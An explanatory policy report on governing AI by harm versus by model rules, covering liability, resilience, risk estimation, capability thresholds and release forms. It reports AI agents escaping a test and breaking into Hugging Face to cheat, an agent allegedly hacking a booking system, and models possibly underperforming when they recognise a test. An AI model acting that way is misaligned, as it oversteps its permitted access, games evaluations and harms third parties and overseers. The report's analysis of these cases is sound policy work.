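Another objection is that almost anything useful is dual-use. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) raised it in 2024 in comments to the US standards agency NIST on its draft guidance about "dual-use foundation models". ICLE thought the label was nearly meaningless as a basis for regulation and created an unwarranted presumption that a model is harmful. It wanted rules to address "specific and demonstrable harms". Its second choice was another US agency's test of marginal risk, meaning any risk that a model with published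 weights adds beyond that of closed models, other technologies and models already available.

The label "dual-use" is more meaningful than ICLE suggests. NIST's draft covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so, a definition that excludes most software. Kitchen knives and ammonium nitrate are also both dual-use, and the law treats them differently. ICLE's stronger objection is that the draft listed some risks without making clear whether developers also had to look for others.

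The objection that one ability can do both good and harm is harder to answer. In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes a model that tutors children excellently because it knows a great deal and explains it well. The same two qualities would help a criminal, so a rule that removed them would also deprive the children of their tutor. But Leicht also uses the example against rules based on harm, because a company that has helped millions of students gets no credit for that when one victim sues. He would rather regulate what goes into AI, including the conduct of the companies that build it.

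### Is existing law enough?

Many harmful uses of AI are already crimes. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. ICLE would like courts to decide the rest case by case and to place responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, which economists call the "least-cost avoider". That may be a bank in one case and the developer in another. If a model gives false medical advice to everyone who asks about a certain drug, the developer can correct it once, while thousands of clinics would each have to discover the error. If a clinic feeds the model the wrong patient's records, only the clinic can prevent the mistake.

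In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reply that laws written for other industries and purposes make a poor foundation. They borrow the programmers' idea of "technical debt", in which untidy code saves time at first but makes every new feature take longer to add. AI now depends on data brokers, cloud computing and search engines, whose problems the United States never dealt with. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to overhaul existing laws and create an expert agency.

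In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Slabe (2026) reports in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that outside investigators found that about 700 agents took part. A person who did the same would have committed a series of crimes. But an AI model isn't a legal person, and American and English law generally convict a company only if someone who works for it had a guilty mind. Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser, concludes that no existing offence squarely covers what happened.

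Rules on use would not have covered the break-in either, because no customer was using the agents. A safety check done only when a company released a model would not have covered it.

### Defending the target

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most of the effort into protecting potential targets of attack. They are well known for *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which argues that society can manage AI much as it has managed earlier technologies. They called for "resilience", the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly recommends regulating the whole chain of events that leads to a harm instead of the AI system alone. For example, if a fraudster uses a model to write a convincing message to a pensioner, a bank that delays large transfers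 to new accounts may stop the theft, whichever model wrote the message.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons for setting a high bar for government restrictions on releasing models. The restrictions target harms that may never happen. They burden the companies that build the tools and the public that benefits from them, rather than the people who would cause the harm. Governments also often impose them by emergency order, without the usual democratic checks.

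Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would work. Controls on nuclear weapons are enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and eventually even paid access to hosted ones.

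Their main example of resilience comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than a human can. Attackers use these programs, but defenders have gained more from them because they have fuller access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker who gets good advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments could therefore require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

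Kapoor and Narayanan concede a good deal to those who would attach rules to the model. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage before defences caught up, and teenagers took down leading shopping sites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and the American government has been slow to help them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that even a few months' delay has some value if defences take years to build and an attack takes a week. They think testing models before release could help if it gives defenders time to prepare.

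The break-in at Hugging Face changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still described resilience as the most neglected defence and wanted it to become a central part of a "broad portfolio". So the leading advocates of defending the target now favour some rules on developers as well.

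### The case for rules on the model

A model can reach hospitals, banks, schools and criminals on the day it is released, so a developer that fixes a fault before then protects people wherever the model is used. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends heavily on developers' choices. For example, a model's usefulness to someone planning a cyberattack depends on what safeguards the developer added and how well it tested them.

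Amodei has asked for progressively stronger rules. In June 2026, he proposed compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under this proposal, a government agency could block a model or pull it from the market, as aviation regulators can with an unsafe aircraft. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must also slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The November essay turns this into an outline for legislation, with evaluators inside the companies and limits on how quickly AI may be used to improve itself.

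David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei has a commercial interest in such rules, since an established company can afford tests that might keep out a newcomer. But the rules would also let officials block Anthropic's own releases.

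Malicious users are the hardest case for rules on use. Someone planning a terrorist attack is already risking life in prison, so a further rule on AI use would hardly deter them. A safeguard in a hosted model can obstruct people who don't care about the law, but they can avoid it by downloading an open-weight model from a country that doesn't require safeguards. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls on models to keep expanding once they begin.

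The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI more capable than humans, drew the opposite conclusion about open weights. MIRI (2024) argued in comments to the US government that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that this won't cause significant harm. Nobody can recall the weights if someone later finds a way to draw out abilities that the developer's tests missed. MIRI thought that the models of the time probably posed no catastrophic risk, and that openness helped outside researchers study them. It objected to releasing more powerful models partly on moral grounds, writing that developers should not be allowed to "impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public".

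MIRI estimated in 2024 that open models might be about two years behind the best closed ones. If the gap has since shrunk to a few months, dangerous abilities will reach the public sooner, which makes MIRI's worry more pressing. The smaller gap also makes MIRI's remedy harder to apply, because after one country imposed a rule, someone elsewhere would publish an equivalent model sooner.

### Regulating the company

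Supporters of rules on models also point out that a few developers are easier to oversee than millions of users. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could use the resources needed for training to identify the companies building the largest models and roughly predict those models' capabilities, while leaving users alone. But Caputo warns that this approach is becoming less reliable as companies find other ways to improve their models.

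Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many leading models at programming and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used too little computation for SB 1047 to have covered it. Computation is also difficult to count. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, restart a failed run, or let a model keep learning after release, and a law would have to specify which of these count.

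Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on use can be even more burdensome than rules on models, and cite the EU's AI Act. If 10,000 businesses each spend $5,000 to show that their use of a model is safe, the total is $50 million. Some businesses will decide not to use AI at all, which also hurts the developer. A $10 million test of the model would be much cheaper if it made the other checks unnecessary. It could for some dangers, but no test of a general-purpose model can show whether a particular bank treats its applicants fairly.

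Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate the company instead, through a law covering any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Only about five to ten firms in the United States build the most advanced systems. Officials could look at everything a company does, including how it guards its research secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. Such a law could have applied to OpenAI's tests in July. But a small company with a dangerous model would escape it, and there may be more such companies as training becomes cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that the law should replace every rule on models or uses.

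### Making someone pay

Liability is the purest form of governing by harm. A developer can release a model without permission, and no official has to estimate the risk. If the model injures someone, a court decides who pays, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to be careful.

In American law the usual basis for a claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. To decide what is reasonable, courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, which JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, sets out. A defendant who omitted a precaution is negligent if:

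B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a company's agents have a 1% chance each year of breaking into a hospital's computers and causing $500 million in damage, and that a filter would prevent this. P × L is $5 million a year. If the filter costs $2 million a year, the company is negligent if it goes without one. If it costs $8 million, the company may reasonably do without it, and the hospital bears any loss.

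Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the hospital either way. American courts apply this standard to abnormally dangerous activities, also called ultrahazardous, which remain risky however careful people are. Blasting with dynamite is the classic example. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category, because its developers say that models keep getting better at hacking and that safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, adds that under strict liability judges and juries would no longer have to decipher the latest research to decide what counts as reasonable care. The company hosting a model and the person using it could be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either.

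Strict liability wouldn't persuade the company in the example to buy the $8 million filter, since paying damages averaging $5 million a year is cheaper. But it would affect whether the company runs the agents at all. If they earn it $3 million a year, it would do better to shut them down, unless it can raise its prices. That is a good result if the agents benefit nobody else. If they also save customers $20 million a year, the shutdown would cost society $23 million in benefits to avoid $5 million in expected harm. Slabe raises this objection, noting that strict liability usually applies to activities with a narrow benefit, such as transporting nuclear waste. The objection would be strongest for free open-weight models, whose developers earn little from the benefits their models provide.

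Courts may not accept Porcaro's argument. They have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous category for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, and most hacking causes financial loss or exposes data. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, which is difficult while nobody has settled which precautions are reasonable. Porcaro suggests that state legislatures could act instead.

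The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) lists strict liability for defective products alongside negligence. An article in Lawfare argues that these two doctrines could handle harm from AI agents with a few adjustments. In December 2026 a new EU directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios.

### When nobody pays

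Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer with assets of $1 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. A safeguard that halves the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society and $500,000 to the developer. If it costs $20 million, liability alone gives the developer no reason to buy it.

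Compulsory insurance, like car insurance, would help with moderate losses, but no insurer could cover the largest, and no payment makes up for thousands of deaths. An essay in Noema therefore argues that ordinary damages are too low when an AI system does minor harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages for these near misses, so that developers would pay for the risk they took while they can still afford to.

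A victim may also be unable to find the culprit. If an anonymous attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no record of who did it or which model they used. Even when the user is known, responsibility can be hard to assign. Axios reports that an Australian asked an AI agent to get a place in a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The user hadn't asked the agent to hack anything, and the developer knew nothing about the class. Leicht expects such cases to become common as agents act more independently. But Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that courts can often infer fault from what happened, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

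Some victims have good reasons not to sue. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Slabe would make it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious harm by its AI systems, unless it could prove it took reasonable precautions. Prosecutors could act even if the victim did not sue, and courts could order a company to withdraw a model.

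Lawmakers could also offer developers relief from liability in exchange for oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that private bodies authorised and supervised by the government could certify developers who volunteer. Victims could not sue certified developers over customers' misuse. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that this protection would not cover a model that escaped its developer's control. The plan gives developers a reason to accept inspection, but it could leave victims able to sue only the criminal who misused the model, who might be unable to pay.

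### What counts as harm?

Some critics, including the law professor Margot Kaminski in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), think both camps focus too much on managing risk. Risk regulation generally assumes that people will adopt a technology and tries to fix its faults, when it might sometimes be better not to use the technology. This approach works best on harms that officials can count, and it can present a political choice as a technical one. It also seldom compensates people who are harmed.

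A program that screens job applicants might wrongly reject 4% of them, where human recruiters wrongly reject 6%. A risk assessment would probably favour the program. But a rejected applicant may want to know why, to have a person reconsider the decision, or to be compensated if it was discriminatory, and a lower average error rate provides none of these. If most of the wrongly rejected applicants come from one ethnic group, the average also does not show the main problem.

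*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) applies a similar criticism to the debate about the most advanced models. It argues that when people treat risk as a property of a model, they leave it to engineers and pay less attention to rights, accountability and remedies. Reports on the break-in at Hugging Face described "rogue" agents. The outside investigators treated governance as beyond their scope, although they detailed several decisions by people at OpenAI that had contributed to the break-in.

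The objection applies most strongly to writers who treat a dangerous capability as a risk in itself. Jackson and colleagues, who separate the two, would agree that the harm depends on people and circumstances. Rights and risk rules can also coexist, as in EU data protection law. A right to compensation would do little for the victims of a pandemic, so rights don't remove the need to prevent one.

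### Facts and values

The two camps disagree partly about facts that researchers could in principle establish. They could measure how many months pass before an open-weight model matches the best closed one, and how quickly hospitals fix security flaws after a warning. If the gap between models were five years, the argument that restrictions provide too little time would be much weaker. If hospitals could fix their flaws within a week, there would be less reason to delay a release. Whether the threat of lawsuits makes AI companies more careful is also a factual question, though it may take years of cases to answer.

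Better data would not settle every disagreement. Suppose everyone agreed that holding back a model for six months would prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, but would also delay a medical discovery, and that 100 people would die because of the delay. The expected number of deaths is 100 either way. MIRI would presumably hold the model back, because the public never consented to the gamble. Kapoor and Narayanan would ask why people who have done nothing wrong should lose access to a useful tool because of what a criminal might do. Kaminski would ask who decided that the comparison should count only deaths.

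## Can the risk of releasing an AI model be estimated in advance?

Governing AI by risk requires an estimate of the risk, preferably before a model has hurt anyone. For deliberate misuse, a simple estimate multiplies four factors:

added harm per year = people with access × share who attempt harm × added chance of success × harm per success

The third factor is the difference the AI model makes. If an attacker would succeed 3% of the time without it and 5% of the time with it, the model adds 2 percentage points. A fuller estimate would also count people who attempt an attack only because the model exists.

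Here is an example in which every number is invented. A company plans to release a model that is good at biology to 20 million people. Each year 1 in 2 million of them, or 10 people, tries to use it for a mass killing. The model raises each attacker's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is:

20,000,000 × 1/2,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year

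If medical researchers with the same model would save 200 lives a year, the company should release it. But the estimate of the added chance of success, 1 in 10,000, is close to a guess. If the chance is actually 1 in 100, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year and the release is a terrible mistake. At 1 in 500, expected deaths equal the lives saved, so the company should not release the model if the chance is higher than that.

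An experiment could not easily settle the matter, because nobody could ethically let would-be attackers carry out their attacks. By the same arithmetic as for rare side effects, a trial would also need about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if 1 in 100 succeed, and about 30,000 if 1 in 10,000 do.

A rough estimate can still help the company choose how to release the model. Suppose it could offer the model only to vetted users, which would keep out 99% of the attackers but reduce the lives saved from 200 to 150.

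| Added chance of success | Net lives saved per year, public release | Net lives saved per year, vetted users only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 199.9 | About 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 190 | 149.9 |
| 1 in 100 | −800 | 140 |

Vetting leads to about 50 more deaths a year if the danger is small and 940 fewer if it is large. A company that could not tell how large the danger was would have good reason to choose vetting, provided that it actually kept out 99% of attackers.

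### Ruling a risk out

If a model gives attackers no help, the third factor is zero, so the product is zero however many attackers there are. A convincing test showing that the model can't help is therefore enough to rule out added risk from the danger tested. If a test finds that the model can help, the added risk may be large or negligible, depending on the other factors.

However, it is hard to prove that a model cannot do something. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a test in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, finished six times out of ten. Opus 4.6's ten failures are weak evidence that it cannot finish, because a model that succeeds 26% of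 the time would still fail ten times in a row about once in twenty. Models also get further when they can use more computation, and the testers found no point at which this stopped helping, so an attacker with a larger budget might succeed where the testers did not. A model that recognises a test may also perform below its real ability.

In 2025, some companies added safeguards to their models because they could not rule out dangerous biological abilities. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI with GPT-5. This policy puts the burden of proof on whoever believes a model is harmless, and it will sometimes restrict harmless models.

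### From tolerable risk to a capability threshold

The idea of using a tolerable level of risk to set capability thresholds comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Its analysts then map how a model could lead to harm and work backwards to the capability at which the risk would become too high.

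In the invented example, suppose a regulator will tolerate 50 expected deaths a year. With 10 attackers and 10,000 deaths per success, the highest acceptable added chance is:

50 ÷ (10 × 10,000) = 1 in 2,000

Experts would then choose a test score that they think corresponds to 1 in 2,000, and developers would only have to measure the score, much as laboratories do when they classify dangerous goods. But the threshold would still depend on guesses about the number of attackers and deaths. If there are actually 100 attackers, the limit should have been 1 in 20,000.

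Other industries set limits on risk directly. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. But there is no consensus limit for large disasters that AI regulators could copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

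Starting from risk lets a company measure different dangers in the same unit. A company that sets its hacking and biology thresholds separately may accept far more expected deaths from one than from the other without noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for executives to decide, once a model is ready, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. But it gives them a reason to want a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest assigning different stages of an attack to different assessors, so that no single person can steer the overall estimate.

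They nevertheless concluded in 2024 that estimates were too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. They wanted companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, and to use risk estimates to help set them. An estimate also covers only the scenarios its makers think of, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

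### Putting numbers on cybercrime

Researchers have got furthest with cyberattacks, because there are records of past ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. For each, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They first used crime statistics and case studies to estimate these numbers for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, and then asked how each would change as AI improved.

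They measured the AI's skill by the hardest task it could complete on one of two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine security experts estimated what an attacker could do with an AI that had solved a given task. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible totals.

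This scenario alone could require 50 estimates from each expert. The researchers therefore also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. The simulated experts agreed fairly well with the human ones about probabilities, but they predicted less total risk and expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. Using them to save time might therefore give a falsely reassuring answer.

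In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. None of the four factors consistently explained most of the increase. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they published so that critics could identify the specific numbers they disagreed with.

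Their estimates also assume that attackers can fully use the AI's dangerous abilities, so they do not measure the effect of safeguards. The benchmarks also quickly became too easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench's tasks in 2025. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as a measure because it could no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

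### Bayesian networks

Murray and colleagues arranged their estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each item has a table showing how its probabilities depend on its causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposed using such networks to decide when AI has made cyber risk intolerable. The paper sketches one for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or infect computers. The network connects how well AI writes with how well email filters work and whether an employee opens the message.

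A smaller network shows the arithmetic. In an experiment that they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose that AI writes half of all phishing messages, and that filters let through 40% of those and 20% of the rest. The share of all messages that lead to a click is:

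0.5 × 0.40 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.108 + 0.012 = 12%

The network can also be used to work back from an outcome to its likely cause. If an employee has clicked on a message, the chance that AI wrote it is 0.108 ÷ 0.12, or 90%. If a better filter lets through only 5% of the AI-written messages, the share of all messages that lead to a click drops from 12% to about 2.6%. The AI is as capable as before, so testing it alone would not reveal this change.

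Analysts can update the tables as evidence arrives and enter expert judgement where there is no data. Engineers have used Bayesian networks in this way for ship collisions and chemical accidents, which are rare but can be catastrophic. However, the phishing network is only an illustration, and nobody has yet tested whether a network like it can predict AI-enabled crime.

Such networks also have technical limits. Their arrows cannot form a loop, so it is hard to represent criminals changing their methods to get around a filter that was built to stop them. The tables also grow quickly, since an item with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. Good data to fill them is scarce, and some of the available data comes from security companies that benefit from making a threat look large. Recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in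 the same quarter of 2025, but it is unclear from these counts how many of the extra attacks involved AI.

### A price for each form of release

Anterola and colleagues combined expected harm with the form of release, which Murray and colleagues had left out. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). They divided this cost among ten kinds of attack, then estimated how many more attempts AI would make possible and how often those would succeed.

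For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with a model like Claude Mythos Preview. They took the 60% success rate from the simulated network, and assumed $4 million in damage per success:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The estimates for all ten kinds of attack added up to $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use the model through its developer's servers. The estimates were then multiplied by an exposure factor for each other form of release. Open weights have a factor of 2, because users can remove the safeguards and build the model into automated tools. The factor for trusted access varies with the attacker, from 0.001 for unskilled criminals to 0.09 for governments, which can more easily pose as legitimate customers.

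| Form of release | Added damage per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Hosted, open to the public | $67.9 billion |
| Hosted, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion |

The limit used was $1 billion, the property damage threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. That is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that comes with public access. This replaces a vague promise of "adequate safeguards" with a target an auditor could check, for instance by measuring how often impostors pass the vetting.

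The figures are weak. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors and most other inputs themselves, as illustrations, so trusted access looks safe largely because they assumed that it keeps almost all criminals out. Multiplying estimates for each stage of a ransomware attack gives a success rate of 8.4%, but they used 60%. Their total is for a whole year and comes mostly from small crimes, whereas SB 53's limit applies to a single incident. They also left out how AI helps defenders. If that help prevented three quarters of the added phishing, fraud and other common crime, the total for public access would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above the limit.

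Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should need stronger safeguards once it completes the whole 32-step attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts, with a fixed computing budget. They accept that this threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. Even for a model that never completes the attack, the dollar calculation gives $49.9 billion a year, about 50 times the limit, because most of the total comes from common crimes that require less skill. They justify the threshold by the jump from no completions to some, which happened in the spring of 2026. The paper offers a way to compare forms of release, but its threshold is therefore an ordinary capability threshold.

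For AI that automates AI research, they did not try to estimate harm, because there is no precedent. They instead propose a threshold based on speed, which a company would cross if its models improved at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on a combined index of benchmarks in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate of about 16 points a year, which is below the threshold.

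All these methods also assume that human attackers' capacity limits the number of attacks. That may stop being true when AI agents can work around the clock without supervision. The four-factor formula also doesn't fit the break-in at Hugging Face, because no person had set out to attack the company.

### Compared with what?

Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring marginal risk, the harm that a release adds, wherever AI worsens an existing danger. Criminals attacked computers long before AI could help them, for example, so a developer should not be held responsible for all cybercrime. The researchers recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

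The estimated risk of releasing a model depends on the baseline. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with an open-weight model that anyone can already download. A new model raises this to 5.2%. That is a gain of 4.2 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 0.2 points compared with the AI already available. The 0.2-point figure is the right one for deciding whether to withhold the new model, since attackers could still use the old one. A government deciding how much to spend on defences would find the 4.2-point figure more useful.

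Companies have chosen different baselines. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological and chemical threats uses the tools available in 2021, so its baseline doesn't change as AI improves. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI. Amazon assesses what a model adds beyond other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline rises whenever a competitor releases something.

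When each release is judged against what is already available, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a rule allows any release that increases risk by less than 15% over this baseline, and ten releases in a row each add 10%. All ten pass, but together they multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Jackson and colleagues object to comparing new models only with earlier AI because this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. The problem gets worse if companies include the models they expect from rivals in the baseline, because each may then take risks on the grounds that the others will.

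One remedy is to limit the total risk as well as the risk each release adds. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each about 30 in a million, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI regulator could similarly track the combined risk from all released models and compare it with the level in a fixed year. That would be fairer to the public than judging every release against the last one, but it would be hard to decide which company must hold back when the total gets too high.

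A baseline without AI is also becoming harder to observe. As criminals and laboratories adopt AI for routine work, fewer recent cases show what people can do without it. Researchers may have to recruit volunteers and withhold AI from some of them.

### Trials in biology

Such trials are especially important in biology, because there have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks to learn from. Anterola and colleagues could not set a quantitative threshold for biological weapons, because no existing test is at once recognised across companies, still hard for the best models, and relevant to every stage of an attack.

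The stages matter because an attacker must succeed at all of them. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a 1% chance of carrying out the laboratory work, for an overall chance of 0.5%. An AI that guaranteed a workable plan would double the overall chance to 1%. It could raise the chance further only by helping with the laboratory work. A risk estimate therefore has to treat evidence about knowledge, plans and practical work separately.

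AI models already outperform most experts on tests of knowledge. In 2026, leading models scored about 52% on a test of practical virology questions, compared with about 22% for human experts.

Evidence on whether AI models help people plan biological attacks is mixed. In 2024 the research institute RAND had some teams plan attacks using an AI model and the internet, and others using only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Anthropic later ran trials in which participants wrote laboratory protocols. Scores were 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just below the factor of 2 that the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. The samples were small and the ratios were reported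 without confidence intervals, so the rise and the later dip may both be due to chance.

The best evidence on practical work is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, which Hong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

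This is reassuring about the AI of mid-2025, since models that beat experts on paper did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The models were also more than a year old by December 2026. Anterola and colleagues argue that laboratory robots, or AI that coaches a scientist through smart glasses, could make the need for hands-on skill less of a barrier. They also cite a 2025 paper by Brent and McKelvey that disputes how much protection this barrier ever gave.

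### Recorded misuse

There is direct evidence of harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal with limited technical skills had used its coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in about a month. The agent scanned for weak points, broke into networks and wrote ransom notes, some demanding up to $500,000. In November 2025 the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to spy on technology companies and government agencies. It estimated that the AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself.

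The first case suggests that AI can add new attackers, and the second suggests that it can help skilled attackers do more. Google's security analysts saw a similar change. In 2023 they found that attackers made very limited use of generative AI, but by January 2025 government-backed groups were using Google's Gemini for research, phishing and writing code.

These cases prove that people misuse hosted models, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often. The companies see only what happens on their own servers, so they miss what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. They may also miss careful attackers, and they choose what to publish. There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened without AI. The Chinese group might have attacked the same targets anyway, more slowly and with more staff.

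Even the total damage from cybercrime is uncertain. Victims in the US and elsewhere reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion worldwide estimate. Public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit them. If incident reports recorded which model an attacker used, and whether it was hosted or open-weight, researchers could begin to replace assumed exposure factors with measured ones.

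## Can access to a dangerous capability be limited after release?

Anterola and colleagues estimated that trusted access would add far less damage than open weights, largely because they assumed that vetting keeps out almost all criminals. Whether a developer can limit access in this way depends on what it can still see, change and withdraw after release.

| After release, can the developer... | Hosted, open to the public | Hosted, trusted access | Open weights |
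|---|---|---|---|
| see what people do with the model? | Mostly | Mostly, and it knows who they are | No |
| strengthen the safeguards? | Yes | Yes, separately for each group | Only in new versions |
| cut off one user? | Yes, but the user may open another account | Yes | No |
| withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No |

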